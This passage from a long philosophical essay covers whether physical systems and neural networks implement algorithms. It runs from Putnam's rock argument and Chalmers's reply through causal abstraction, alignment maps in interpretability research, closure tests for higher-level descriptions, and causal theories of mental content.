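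Over the same six minutes, a rock's total physical state, meaning the exact condition of every particle and field in it, changes all the time. Putnam assumes that the rock is never in exactly the same total state twice. He restricts the theorem to open systems, meaning systems that outside influences can reach, because light and gravity from a changing world leave slightly different traces in the rock at every moment. Let s1 be the collection of total states the rock passes through in the first minute, s2 the collection for the second, and so on.

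| Minute | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock's total states | s1 | s2 | s3 | s4 | s5 | s6 |
| Automaton's state | A | B | C | A | B | C |

Putnam defines each of the automaton's states using "or". The rock is in state A whenever its total state belongs to s1 or s4, in B whenever it belongs to s2 or s5, and in C whenever it belongs to s3 or s6. No total state is assigned two letters, because none occurs twice. Under these definitions, the rock goes through A, B, C, A, B, C, just as the automaton does. Putnam also argues that the steps are causal. Given the rock's total state in the first minute and the outside influences on it, the laws of physics determine that it will be in one of the s2 states a minute later, so being in A leads to being in B.

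The same method works for any other open system and any other automaton of this kind. Searle makes a similar but less formal argument about a wall instead of a rock. He argues that a wall has so many molecules that some pattern in their movements must match the program, but he doesn't construct a mapping. Putnam's proof requires only that the object keep changing, so it also applies to small, simple objects.

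WordStar is a harder case than the automaton because it responds to what a user types, and the proof doesn't cover inputs. For automata with inputs and outputs, Putnam argued that anything with the right outward behaviour would count as an implementation, whatever happened inside it. This is a problem for functionalism, which holds that the organisation of the inner states matters.

### Chalmers's reply

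The philosopher David Chalmers, who defends the computational approach, answered Putnam in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996). He objected that the mapping covers only what the rock happened to do, whereas a program also determines what would have happened in other circumstances. For example, if SCORE had held 40 instead of 25 when the player hit the target, it would have changed to 45. If a cloud had shaded the rock in the first minute, however, the rock's total state would probably have been outside all six collections. Putnam's definitions would then not have given that state a letter or determined which letter came next.

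Chalmers himself pointed out that requiring the transitions to hold counterfactually is not enough. A good clock goes from each reading to the next whatever happens around it. If readings 1 to 6 stand for A, B, C, A, B, C, then the clock would have gone on to A if it had been in C. Some automata also have states that a particular run never reaches, such as a state D that leads to A. Adding a dial to the clock, with a different setting for each such starting point, accounts for these states. Anything that contains a clock and a dial therefore implements every automaton without inputs.

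Chalmers attributed the problem to the automata's states, which have no internal structure. He proposed using combinatorial state automata instead, in which each state is a list of components. To implement one, a system must have a separate part for each component, and the parts must affect one another as the automaton's rules require, for every combination of values. For example, an adder for two eight-bit numbers must produce the right sum for all 65,536 pairs of inputs, with a separate part for each bit. A rock is very unlikely to have parts that do this. Searle allowed that a stricter definition of this kind might rule out his wall.

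Chalmers's reply leaves two things to settle, namely what counts as a part and which ways of matching parts to components are legitimate.

### Causal abstraction

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) develops the same idea with mathematical tools for reasoning about causes. It treats both the physical system and the program as causal models. A causal model consists of variables, each with a set of possible values and a rule that determines its value from those of certain other variables. An intervention overrides some of these rules, most simply by holding a variable at a fixed value.

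Let L be the detailed, low-level model and H the simpler, high-level one. The main condition for H to be an abstraction of L is that, for every low-level intervention i that has a high-level counterpart,

τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i)).

On the left, L_i is the low-level model after intervention i, and Run(L_i) is the list of values that all its variables then take. The function τ (tau) translates this list into values of the high-level variables. On the right, the function ω (omega) translates the intervention, so ω(i) is the high-level counterpart of i. H_ω(i) is the high-level model after that intervention, and Run again gives the resulting values. Intervening on the low-level model and translating the result must therefore give the same values as translating the intervention and running the high-level model.

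The game score meets this condition. Someone writes the byte for 60 into SCORE, and the player then hits a five-point target. Here i is writing the byte, and ω(i) is setting the score to 60. The function τ translates the resulting byte as 65, the same score the rules of the game give. Supplying an ordinary input also counts as an intervention, so the models must also agree when an input is supplied and nothing else is changed.

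In the simplest kind of abstraction, which Geiger and colleagues call constructive, each high-level variable has its own group of low-level variables, and the groups don't overlap. This corresponds to Chalmers's requirement of separate parts. The high-level description leaves out low-level variables that belong to no group.

### A network that compares two pairs

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the definition with a task that psychologists have given to children and animals. The subject sees two pairs of objects and has to decide whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. Two squares are like two circles, for example, and a square with a circle is like a smiling face with a frowning one. Chimpanzees and two-year-old children can do this if they are first given symbols to help them.

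An obvious algorithm compares the first two objects, compares the last two, and then compares the results. As a causal model, it has four inputs, A1 to A4. The variable B1 is 1 if A1 and A2 are equal and 0 otherwise, B2 is defined the same way for A3 and A4, and the answer C is 1 if B1 and B2 are equal.

The network has four inputs, x1 to x4, each of which is 0 or 1, followed by two layers of four units and a single output. Every unit, including the output, replaces a negative total with zero. The totals in the first layer are x1 − x2, x2 − x1, x3 − x4 and x4 − x3. If x1 and x2 are equal, the first two units are both 0, and otherwise one of them is 1, so their sum, d1, is the size of the difference between x1 and x2. The sum of the other two units, d2, is the size of the difference between x3 and x4.

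The totals in the second layer are d1 − d2, d2 − d1, d1 and d2. The weights from these units to the output are 1, 1, −0.99 and −0.99. An output of 0 means "yes, alike", and anything above 0 means "no".

If only one pair differs, the output is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, which means "no". If neither pair differs, everything is 0. If both differ, the first two units in the second layer are 0 and the last two are 1, so the total is −1.98, which the output unit replaces with 0. The minus signs are necessary because weights of +0.99 would give 1.98, which is the wrong answer.

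To show that the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of this network, one matches B1 to the first two units in the first layer and B2 to the other two. Each of these variables is 1 when its two units are equal. C is 1 when the output is 0. The second layer has no counterpart in the algorithm.

One can test the match with an interchange intervention, which replaces part of the network's internal state with the value it takes on another input. With the input (1, 1, 0, 1), the first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the answer should be "no". One could then replace the values of the second pair of first-layer units with their values from an input in which x3 and x4 are equal.

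| | First-layer units | Second-layer units | Output | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary run on (1, 1, 0, 1) | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.01 | no |
| After the swap | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | yes |

In the algorithm, the swap corresponds to changing B2 from 0 to 1. B1 is already 1, so C changes from 0 to 1, as the network's output does. Other swaps give the right result too. The output depends on the first layer only through d1 and d2, each of which is either 0 or 1, so there are just four combinations to check.

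### Alignment maps

This network is tidy because people designed it that way, but training usually spreads a variable over many units that also carry other variables. Suppose a network uses two quantities, p and q, and one unit holds p + q while another holds p − q. Half the sum of the units equals p, though neither unit corresponds to p alone. To change p, one can translate the activations into p and q, make the change, and translate back. If p and q are both 1, the units hold 2 and 0, and changing only p to 0 changes both units, to 1 and −1.

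A function that translates activations in this way is called an alignment map. It must be reversible, so that one can recover the network's own activations after a swap. The map in the example is linear, since it only multiplies the activations by fixed numbers and adds the results. Geiger and colleagues report that in a network that had learned the task with two pairs, no grouping of units matched the algorithm, but a match appeared after a rotation of the activations, which is also a linear map.

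They therefore say that a system implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of some permitted translation of the system. This loosens Chalmers's requirement considerably, because half the sum of two units isn't a separate part of the machine the way a register is. It also makes whether a system implements an algorithm depend on which translations are permitted.

### Any algorithm in any network

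Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if all reversible alignment maps are permitted, one can map any network to any algorithm for the task that the network performs. The theorem has five assumptions:

- It must be possible to list the inputs one by one, even if the list never ends. This is true of texts and of digital images.
- Different inputs must produce different activations in every layer, so that the network never loses information about its input.
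- In every layer, there must be some activations that would lead to each possible output.
- The network must be big enough to give each of the algorithm's variables a unit of its own, in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
- The network must give the correct outputs for the task.

These are fairly mild conditions for a large language model. Sutter and colleagues prove that, ignoring rounding, a transformer (the type of network used in most language models) almost certainly preserves all the information about its input while its weights are still random. But the hand-built network above loses some information about its input. Its first-layer activations are the same for (1, 1, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 0, 1), so no alignment map could find the value of x1 in that layer, and the theorem doesn't apply.

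The proof builds an alignment map that carries out the algorithm's computation itself. Because the inputs can be listed, so can all the activations they produce in a given layer, and each activation can be given a different code number. The map then writes a version of this code into each translated variable. Each variable therefore contains complete information about the input, including whatever value the algorithm needs that variable to have.

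Suppose someone swaps one of these variables for its value on a different input. The layer then contains the code for, say, input 7 in one place and the code for input 12 in another. This combination never occurs when the network runs normally, so the map can translate it back into any unused activations. The map's builder can work out what the algorithm would output after the swap and choose activations that make the rest of the network produce that output. Enough unused activations always remain, because activations vary continuously and only a countable number are already in use.

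Putnam defined A as a list of unrelated states of a rock, and this map is a similar list for a network. But the network passes a test that the rock fails, because its output changes as the algorithm predicts under every swap of this kind. Geiger and colleagues therefore regard the theorem as a stronger triviality argument than the earlier ones. The theorem assumes that the network already gives correct outputs, and Putnam had similarly thought that the right outward behaviour would be enough for a system with inputs.

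### Untrained networks

The proof shows that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone could find it. Sutter and colleagues tried to find such maps by training them. They measured success by interchange intervention accuracy, the proportion of swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction. They compared maps that only select individual units, linear maps, and non-linear maps in the form of reversible neural networks.

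They first used a task that involved comparing two pairs, and a network with three layers of sixteen units that got more than 99% of ordinary inputs right. For the algorithm with two separate comparisons, the accuracy of linear maps fell substantially in the third layer, but non-linear maps were nearly perfect in every layer. They then tried untrained networks with random weights. The most complex maps reached over 80% accuracy on these, where guessing would be right about half the time.

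Their other main task was indirect object identification. Given "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", a language model should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one inner variable, which records whether the person giving is the first or second name, and it outputs the other name. Sutter and colleagues tested it on Pythia, a family of language models whose developers released copies from many stages of training. Of the four models they used, only the two larger ones, with 160 million and 410 million weights, ever learned the task. But with non-linear maps, the accuracy was 100% on untrained models of all four sizes.

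The results for the 410-million-weight model also depended on the complexity of the map. The model began to get the task right after about 3,000 training steps. The most complex map was nearly perfect at every stage, including before training. Simpler non-linear maps became perfect during training, and linear maps were nearly perfect only on the fully trained model. So training seems to change how the model stores the information, but one can detect the change only by limiting the map's complexity.

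The theorem assumes a network that performs the task correctly, yet untrained models also score 100%. The proof uses that assumption only to guarantee that the network and the algorithm agree on runs without swaps. After a swap, the map can produce activations that lead to whatever output the algorithm requires, even in a network that gets ordinary sentences wrong. Interchange intervention accuracy counts only runs with swaps, which is probably why a network that can't do the task can get a perfect score.

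This also means that the 100% score does not show that the untrained models implement the algorithm. Causal abstraction also requires the algorithm and the network to agree on ordinary inputs, and here they don't. Readers therefore need both the network's ordinary accuracy and its interchange accuracy, as Sutter and colleagues report, to interpret either number.

Reversible networks learned good maps for most of the algorithms that Sutter and colleagues describe. The clear exception was an algorithm that compares pairs of objects and whose inner variable is a copy of the first object. Its accuracy stayed at about 50% with every kind of map. Geiger and colleagues are therefore too general when they remark that the maps in these experiments were strikingly difficult to find and that even reversible networks with many layers could not learn them.

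A follow-up experiment suggests why. When the non-linear map had only 1,000 examples to fit instead of 1.28 million, it reached over 99% on those examples, so the information about the first object was still in the network. But the network had almost erased the differences that don't matter for the task. Among inputs for which both comparisons come out the same way, the smallest distance between any two fell from about 0.085 at the input to 0.0003 in the third layer. For inputs that differ in at least one comparison, it fell from about 0.16 to 0.015. The map, though very flexible, didn't have the capacity to recover the erased differences for over a million inputs.

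### Several algorithms in one small network

A network can match more than one algorithm even without an exotic alignment map. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough for them to check every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed exclusive or, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Several algorithms compute this function. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another checks whether only the first input is 1, checks whether only the second is, and outputs 1 if either check succeeds.

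Méloux and colleagues tested only two candidate algorithms on this network. Both matched it perfectly under interchange interventions, each in several places. They also started from the network, looking for parts that could compute exclusive or on their own and then asking which logic gates the units in those parts might be. Many parts qualified, and a single part could have several consistent interpretations.

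The maps in these experiments only assigned activations of chosen units to 0 or 1. Some of the interpretations may differ only in labelling, just as a circuit can be an AND gate or an OR gate depending on which voltage counts as 1. Interpretations that involve different algorithms are a bigger problem for anyone who wants to infer what a state represents from the program. If an inner state represents that at least one input is 1 under one algorithm, and that only the first input is 1 under another, the experiment gives no reason to prefer either.

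Méloux and colleagues compared explanations of the same behaviour that simplified the network in the same way, so a difference in level of description can't explain the disagreement between the algorithms. They suggest that researchers might not need a unique explanation if they only want to predict and control a network. That seems reasonable for many engineering purposes, but it doesn't help determine what the network's states represent.

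### Which maps to permit

An obvious restriction is to permit only linear maps. This makes sense because the next layer can immediately use any variable that is available as a weighted sum of activations. The code numbers in the proof by Sutter and colleagues are not available this way, and only the person who built the map can use them.

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, provide some evidence that linear comparisons detect real differences between algorithms. They wrote six procedures for checking whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and two look for duplicates by counting. They built each procedure into 100 networks, so they knew which procedure each network used. They then measured how similar the networks' activations were, allowing for linear translation between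 them. Networks with the same procedure were hard to tell apart. On a scale where 1 means indistinguishable, the average was 0.43 among the four sorting procedures and 0.01 between sorting and counting.

However, some networks store information that a linear map would miss. Geiger and colleagues cite small networks, trained to repeat sequences of symbols, that store each symbol as a direction in the space of activations and its position in the sequence as a magnitude. They knew of no variable that a large pretrained language model stores non-linearly, but that could change. Sutter and colleagues lean towards the linear view because the linear maps' accuracy followed the Pythia model's own performance fairly closely. They admit that they can't justify this formally, and that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so the maps may be doing part of the task. Requiring linear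 maps also wouldn't rule out either of the two algorithms that the exclusive-or network matched, because it matched both under even simpler maps.

Geiger and colleagues accept that a system implements an algorithm in a minimal sense if any translation produces a match, but they don't think every such match explains something. A good explanation should also predict what the system will do with new inputs. Suppose a child compares pairs of shapes and pairs of faces correctly. If she is really using the algorithm with two separate comparisons, she should also succeed with pairs of arrows, provided she can tell up from down.

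Putnam's rock fails this test, since nobody can say which letter it will be in during the seventh minute without first finding out its total states for that minute. The test also separates a trained Pythia model from an untrained one. In the main experiment, the sentences used to evaluate the maps were new but the names in them were not, and both 410-million-weight models scored 100%. When Sutter and colleagues used entirely new names, they could not find a working map for the untrained model. For the trained one, a non-linear map was still perfect and a linear map did reasonably well. This is the best evidence that the triviality is avoidable in practice.

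Whether the hand-built network implements the comparison algorithm depends on which inputs one includes. It implements the algorithm perfectly for inputs of 0 and 1. But its units can hold other numbers, and with the input (0.001, 0, 1, 0) its output is about 0.008, which means "no". Both pairs differ, so the algorithm's answer is "yes". Geiger and colleagues accept that the choice of inputs depends partly on what people want to explain. Once someone has chosen the inputs, though, it is a matter of fact whether the map predicts the outputs correctly.

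A third option is to start from a theory of what the system's states represent and permit only maps that respect it. Jerry Fodor's slogan for this view was "no computation without representation". It would probably exclude the code-number map, but anyone who hopes to explain content by way of the program can't use it, because the explanation would be circular, as it is on Shagrir's account of the brain cell. Geiger and colleagues avoid this circularity by assuming that the inputs and outputs already have content and asking only about the states in between. If x3 and x4 stand for two facial expressions, then the units that match B2 represent whether the expressions are the same. This seems to be the most promising version of the idea that content comes from a state's role in a program, but it still needs some limit on the maps and a separate explanation of where the inputs get their content.

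### Content without limits on the maps

Without such a limit, states count as playing a role in a program far too easily. Every network that meets the conditions of the theorem by Sutter and colleagues would have states that play the roles in every algorithm for its task, as long as the algorithm fits. If roles were enough for content, a single trained network would represent whether the first two objects match, which object came first, and every other intermediate result that someone could write into an algorithm for the task. Saying that the network represents whether the first two objects match would be true, but it would not distinguish the network from any other that gives the same answers.

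It would also become hard to identify the vehicle, the thing that does the representing. Geiger and colleagues describe a circuit that computes the final answer from all four inputs in one step. It also compares the first two inputs, but nothing else in the circuit uses the result. With a suitable translation, this circuit implements the algorithm with two separate comparisons. But under this translation, changing "the first pair matches" from true to false requires replacing the rule that produces the answer with one that looks only at the last two inputs. Geiger and colleagues conclude that the vehicle in this case can't be a set of the circuit's states and has to be understood in terms of operations that someone could perform on the circuit. Such a vehicle is very different from a memory location that holds a byte.

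Misrepresentation is harder still to account for. When the hand-built network outputs "no" for (0.001, 0, 1, 0), it is natural to say that it has made a mistake, because it treats 0.001 and 0 as the same. But the weights also show that the network outputs "no" whenever the difference within one pair is more than 199 times the difference within the other, and "yes" otherwise. If its job is to compare the differences in this way, none of its outputs can be a mistake.

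Geiger and colleagues see this as a general problem. Whenever a network almost implements one algorithm, it implements another exactly, apparent mistakes included. If the closest match always determined the content, no state could misrepresent anything. They suggest that the simpler algorithm might be the better explanation, or that the right algorithm might be the one a larger system steers the network back towards when it goes wrong. Simplicity favours the comparison of pairs over a rule containing the number 199, but a short description is not obviously a standard that the network can fail to meet. A system that detects its own errors and adjusts to avoid them at least has such a standard built into what it does.

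## Mathematical tests of whether a higher level follows its own rules

When the player hits a five-point target, thousands of transistors switch, and the voltages a moment earlier determine how each one switches. A complete account of the transistors therefore predicts everything the machine does, including the digits on the screen. That seems to leave nothing for the score to cause. The same worry applies to beliefs and nerve cells, and it remains even if a program matches the system perfectly.

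### The exclusion argument

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim turned this worry into an argument about the mind. It starts from the claim that mental states supervene on brain states, meaning two situations can't differ mentally without differing physically. Suppose a monkey's intention to reach for a piece of fruit causes its arm to move. If every physical event has a sufficient physical cause, some pattern of nerve firing was enough to produce the movement. Kim then adds an exclusion principle. List and Menzies, in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, formulate it as the claim that if one property is causally sufficient for an effect, no distinct property that supervenes on it causes that effect. On this argument, the firing pattern caused the arm to move and the intention did not.

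The score supervenes on the transistors, so by the same reasoning it has no causal effect either. The reasoning also applies to the transistors, which supervene on something smaller. Hoel (2025), in *Causal Emergence 2.0*, points out that all causal power would seem to "drain away" to the lowest level of physics.

List and Menzies reply that being sufficient for an effect is not the same as making a difference to it. On their definition, a property makes a difference if the effect occurs in every relevantly similar situation that has the property and in none that lacks it. They use the philosopher Stephen Yablo's example of a pigeon that has been trained to peck at all and only red things and pecks at a crimson target. The target's being crimson was sufficient for the peck, but the pigeon would also have pecked at a scarlet target, so the property that made the difference was being red rather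 than being crimson.

The monkey example comes from real experiments, in which Richard Andersen and colleagues at Caltech recorded from single neurons in a region of monkeys' brains that encodes plans to reach. Their program used the neurons' firing rates to predict which of eight targets a monkey would reach for, and it was right 67.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Many different sequences of firing have the same average rate. If any of those sequences would have sent the arm to the same target, then the intention rather than the particular sequence made the difference, and the higher-level cause excludes the lower-level one. Whether they would have is an empirical question, which a program that is wrong about a third of the time can't settle. List and Menzies accept that the answer varies from case to case. They argue that when the exact realisation of a higher-level cause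 matters, the exclusion principle is false and both levels contain causes.

The game score is a clearer case. The screen would show 60 whether the high wires in the byte for 60 were at 4.9 volts or 4.8, but a different byte in SCORE would change the screen. So what the screen shows depends on the byte and not on the exact voltages.

Some philosophers object that a fair test of a higher-level cause would have to change it without changing the physical details, which supervenience makes impossible. Woodward rejects that requirement in *Modeling Interventions in Multi-level Causal Systems* (2022). Writing 60 into SCORE always changes some voltages, but it would be strange to conclude that writing to memory has no effect on a game. *Anti-reductionist Interventionism* (2023) discusses an objection by Gebharter, who argues that the formal theory of causal networks behind Woodward's account supports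 Kim. Anyone who thinks, as Kim does, that a cause must produce its effect, and not just make a difference to it, will consider the pigeon example irrelevant.

Rolls (2021), in *A Neuroscience Levels of Explanation Approach to the Mind and the Brain*, avoids the competition between levels by denying that one level acts on another. While a program adds *a* to *b*, the processor fetches two numbers and its gates switch. Rolls says that each step of the program still causes the next step, and each state of the gates causes the next state, but neither the program nor the gates act on the other. But people can invent descriptions of a chip in which no state determines the next, and Rolls's proposal needs a way to exclude them.

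### When a higher level is self-contained

*Software in the natural world* (Rosas et al., 2024) offers a mathematical test. It starts from a line of code, c = a + b. The value of c depends on the values of a and b, and the electrons in the transistors make no further difference. The paper proposes calling any process software-like if it is self-contained in this way, whether or not anybody designed it.

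Their test applies to a detailed process that changes step by step, and to a higher-level process that one gets by grouping the detailed states. The simplest requirement is informational closure. The higher level has it if its own past predicts its future as well as the complete detailed past does:

P(higher-level future | detailed past) = P(higher-level future | higher-level past).

Causal closure is defined in terms of causal states, a concept from a field called computational mechanics. Two pasts of a record belong to the same causal state when they give the same probabilities for every possible future. Suppose a system cycles through four states, a, b, c and d, and someone records A for the first two and B for the last two. The record reads AABBAABB. If we know only that the last letter was A, the next could be either letter. But after AA, the next two letters are always BB, and after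 BA they are always AB. The possible pasts therefore fall into four causal states, according to whether they end in AA, AB, BB or BA. The causal states and the probabilities of moving between them make up the smallest machine that predicts the record as well as possible.

Rosas and colleagues first sort higher-level pasts by the higher-level futures they predict. They then sort detailed pasts, also by higher-level futures, to find which distinctions in the detail matter to the higher level. The level is causally closed if the two sortings match. They match in the example, where we can predict that BB comes next either from knowing that the system is in state b or from the record AA.

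Computational closure is a relation between two machines, one that predicts the detailed process and one that predicts the higher-level process. The higher level is computationally closed if merging states of the first machine can produce the second.

### Three states

The system below has three states, and its present state alone determines the probabilities of its next state. Each row gives those probabilities for one present state.

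| Present state | Next is 1 | Next is 2 | Next is 3 | Next is 1 or 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

States 1 and 2 form a group, A, and state 3 is labeled B. State 2 is three times as likely as state 1 to lead to state 1, but both lead back into A with probability 0.7. The higher level therefore has its own rule, by which the system stays in A with probability 0.7 and moves from B to A with probability 0.8. Knowing the exact state, rather than just its letter, doesn't improve predictions of later letters. Rosas and colleagues show that a three-state grouping like this one is closed when the two merged states have the same probability of leading to the third, which here is 0.3.

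If the second row becomes 0.3, 0.1, 0.6, state 2 leads back into the group with probability only 0.4, while state 1 still does so with probability 0.7. The letter A is no longer enough to determine which probability applies. A system that has just arrived from state 3 is equally likely to be in state 1 or state 2, so its probability of staying in A is 0.55. If it stays once, its probability of staying again is about 0.54. The record of past letters helps a little in predicting the next one, but knowing the exact state helps far more.

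In the original system, the other two ways of pairing states fail the test. Grouping 1 with 3, for instance, gives probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6 for staying in the group. So the test excludes many descriptions that the bare mapping view of implementation allows. It can't be applied to Putnam's rock, because it requires a letter for every state the rock could have been in.

### How the closures are related

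Rosas and colleagues prove that informational and causal closure are equivalent, meaning that the higher level's past predicts its future as well as the lower-level detail does if and only if the two sortings match. They also prove that either one guarantees computational closure if the grouping depends only on the system's present state. Their proofs assume that the system has separate, countable states and that its statistics don't change over time.

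Computational closure doesn't guarantee the other two. In one of their examples, states 1 and 3 always lead to state 1 or 2, with equal chances, and states 2 and 4 always lead to state 3 or 4, also with equal chances. Call states 1 and 2 A, and states 3 and 4 B. If the system starts in any of the four with equal probability, the letters look exactly like tosses of a fair coin. The smallest machine for a fair coin has one state, and merging all the states of any machine gives that. So the level is computationally closed. Yet anyone who can see that the system is in state 1 knows for certain that the next letter is A. (A formula in the paper pairs states 1 and 4 instead of 1 and 3, but its table of probabilities gives the version here.)

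Although the definition is called "causal", it uses only probabilities, which people can estimate by observation alone. For example, a barometer's readings might predict its later readings very well, but holding the needle still wouldn't change the weather. Rosas and colleagues say that their test shows what would happen under interventions only if the detailed description leaves out nothing relevant, or if its probabilities would still hold when someone intervened. Otherwise, the test gives only a best guess.

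### A gas and a memory

One of their physical examples is a standard model of diffusion, in which molecules move between two connected chambers. At each step, one randomly chosen molecule moves to the other chamber with a fixed probability. Suppose there are 40 molecules, 30 of them on the left, and the fixed probability is one half. The number on the left falls to 29 with probability 0.375, rises to 31 with probability 0.125, and otherwise stays at 30. These probabilities are the same for all of the roughly 848 million ways to choose which 30 molecules are on the left, so the number on the left is a closed level. This depends on the molecules being alike. If half of them moved more readily than the rest, the probabilities would also depend on which molecules were on the left.

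Their neural example is the Hopfield network, a simple model of how a brain might recall a whole memory from part of it. Each neuron is either on (+1) or off (−1). The network stores patterns in the strengths of its connections, so that two neurons excite each other if they usually match in the stored patterns and inhibit each other if they usually differ. If the network starts near a stored pattern, it tends to move towards that pattern. The higher-level description records only the current activity's overlap with each stored pattern, which is the number of neurons that agree with the pattern minus the number that disagree, divided by the total number of neurons.

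In a network of four neurons that stores one pattern (on, on, off, off), the overlap is (3 − 1) / 4 = 0.5 whether only the first neuron is wrong or only the last. In both cases the first two neurons receive an input of +0.5 and the last two receive −0.5, so the probabilities for the next step are the same. If the network stores several patterns, each neuron's input is calculated by adding or subtracting the overlap for each pattern. The overlaps therefore determine the probabilities for everything the network does next, and Rosas and colleagues conclude that recall takes place at a level that doesn't depend on the details of individual neurons.

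This result is about a model and follows from the formula for its connections, which also connects each neuron to itself. Many versions of the model omit these self-connections, and with many stored patterns the overlaps then no longer determine the probabilities exactly. Real brains fit the formula even less well. Rosas and colleagues also admit that the test is hard to apply to data from large systems, because the predictive machines can be very large.

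### Dennett's real patterns

Daniel Dennett gave a looser test in his 1991 paper *Real Patterns*. He held that a pattern in data is real if some description of the data is shorter than a list of every detail and still supports predictions. The description may contain errors if it saves enough effort to make up for them.

His main example was the Game of Life, a grid of square cells, each of them on or off. At each step, a cell that is on stays on if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, and a cell that is off comes on if exactly three are. All other cells are off at the next step. One arrangement of five cells, the glider, reappears every four steps, one cell further along a diagonal. The cells only switch on and off, but someone who sees a glider on an otherwise empty grid can predict that in 400 steps it will be 100 cells further along the diagonal. Making the same prediction by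 applying the basic rule to every cell in a grid of a thousand by a thousand would take 400 million calculations.

People who play with the Game of Life soon describe it in terms of gliders and "eaters", which destroy gliders and then return to their original shape. Dennett noted that one could build a computer from such parts, and that if it played chess, the best way to predict the grid would be to work out good chess moves. He used this to argue that beliefs are real patterns too, an argument that draws on his wider view about interpretation.

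The two tests give different results for the glider. If another live cell lies in its path, the glider may break up, so a description of the glider alone isn't closed. Dennett would still count the glider as real. He would probably also accept group A in the altered three-state system, because it is a shorter description that predicts something. But closure alone admits some levels that Dennett's test excludes, such as the complete detailed description, which is no shorter, and a single group of all the states, which is as short as possible but predicts nothing of interest.

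Rosas and colleagues class a level as trivial if its machine has a single state. This covers the one-group case and pure noise, such as a stream of random numbers, which is closed because nothing predicts it. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) goes further by comparing how much a level's states predict with how much memory they require. Under this comparison, sorting pasts into causal states is a gain only if it reduces the memory and there was something to predict.

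*The Forward/Inverse Duality of Controlled Emergence* (2026) replaces the yes-or-no test with a measure of error. One can run the detailed system and then translate the result into higher-level terms, or translate first and then apply the higher-level rule. The error is the difference between the two results. In the altered system, a rule that gives A a 0.55 probability of staying is wrong by 0.15 whichever state the system is in. A graded measure like this seems more useful for brains, whose higher levels are unlikely to be perfectly closed.

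### Whether a closed level adds anything

Hoel objects that closure tests identify only good summaries. A grouping can preserve a system's behaviour perfectly without contributing anything to what the system causes. He therefore scores each level by adding two quantities and subtracting 1:

- determinism = 1 − H(next | present) / log₂ n
- specificity = H(next) / log₂ n

Here n is the number of states at that level, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The calculation treats every present state as equally likely. Determinism is high when the present state leaves little doubt about the next, and specificity is high when different present states lead to different next states. A higher level contributes something if it scores better than the level below.

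In one of Hoel's examples, eight states form two blocks of four, and each state leads with equal probability to any of the four in its own block. The eight-state description scores 1/3, because the next state is always uncertain. The two-block description scores 1, because the system never leaves its block. Hoel then changes the probabilities gradually until every state leads only to itself. The system still never leaves its block, but the eight-state description now also scores 1, so the two-block description no longer has an advantage.

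For the three-state system, the formulas give about 0.08 for the three states and 0.01 for the groups A and B. The grouped level therefore scores lower on Hoel's measure than the three states, even though it passes the closure test perfectly.

This is a good reason not to treat closure alone as an answer to Kim. But Hoel accepts that the higher level's contribution vanishes when the lower level has no uncertainty and no two of its states lead to the same result. If engineers could build a 6502 like that, the score would contribute nothing by his measure, although the game would run exactly as before and the score would still be as much a cause on the difference-making account. Hoel's measure therefore seems to reflect how much a description gains by ignoring noise and duplication more than whether the higher level exists.

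*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) also describes closure as a standard for valid explanations, under which a good higher-level description keeps exactly the distinctions that help with prediction. It treats this standard as a special case of causal abstraction, in which interventions on the two levels have to match. McKenzie (2025), in *Emergence*, likewise says that a level is well defined if it is closed. But he identifies emergent properties by their novelty, meaning that the parts lack them, and he considers it unsettled how novelty relates to other features associated with emergence.

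### Closed levels that represent nothing

The number of gas molecules on the left side of a container passes every one of Rosas and colleagues' tests. The number follows its own rule, and further detail about the molecules doesn't improve predictions of it. In their sense, the gas is running software. But the number doesn't represent anything. If 30 molecules are on the left when 20 would be more usual, that isn't a mistake, because no number would be the correct one.

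The Hopfield network seems a stronger candidate for having representational content, because its higher-level variables, the overlaps, measure similarity to a memory. Suppose one network stores patterns made from photographs of faces, and another happens to have exactly the same connections because someone set them by tossing coins. The overlaps follow the same rule in both. If the first network's patterns represent faces and the second's represent nothing, the difference must lie in where the patterns came from or what the network's activity is used for, and closure doesn't measure either.

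## Theories on which content comes from a state's role, history or surroundings

Two memory networks could be identical even though one was made from photographs of faces and the other was wired by coin tosses. If the first represents something that the second does not, then content depends on more than a system's present structure. Theories of content disagree about whether it depends on anything more and, if so, on what.

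The simplest theory is that a state represents whatever causes it. On this view, if seeing a dog makes a certain pattern of nerve cells fire, the pattern represents dogs. Eliasmith (2000), in *How Neurons Mean*, notes that much of neuroscience assumes something like this, but objects that causes are far more common than representations. The pattern's causes also include the light reaching the eye and, more remotely, the dog's ancestors.

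The theory also leaves no room for mistakes. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, describe what Jerry Fodor called the disjunction problem (a disjunction is a statement with "or" in it). In poor light, a horse may set off the same pattern of nerve cell activity as a dog does. We would naturally say that the pattern misrepresents the horse as a dog. But if a state represents whatever causes it, the pattern means "dog, or horse in poor light", and it is correct.

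### Causal role

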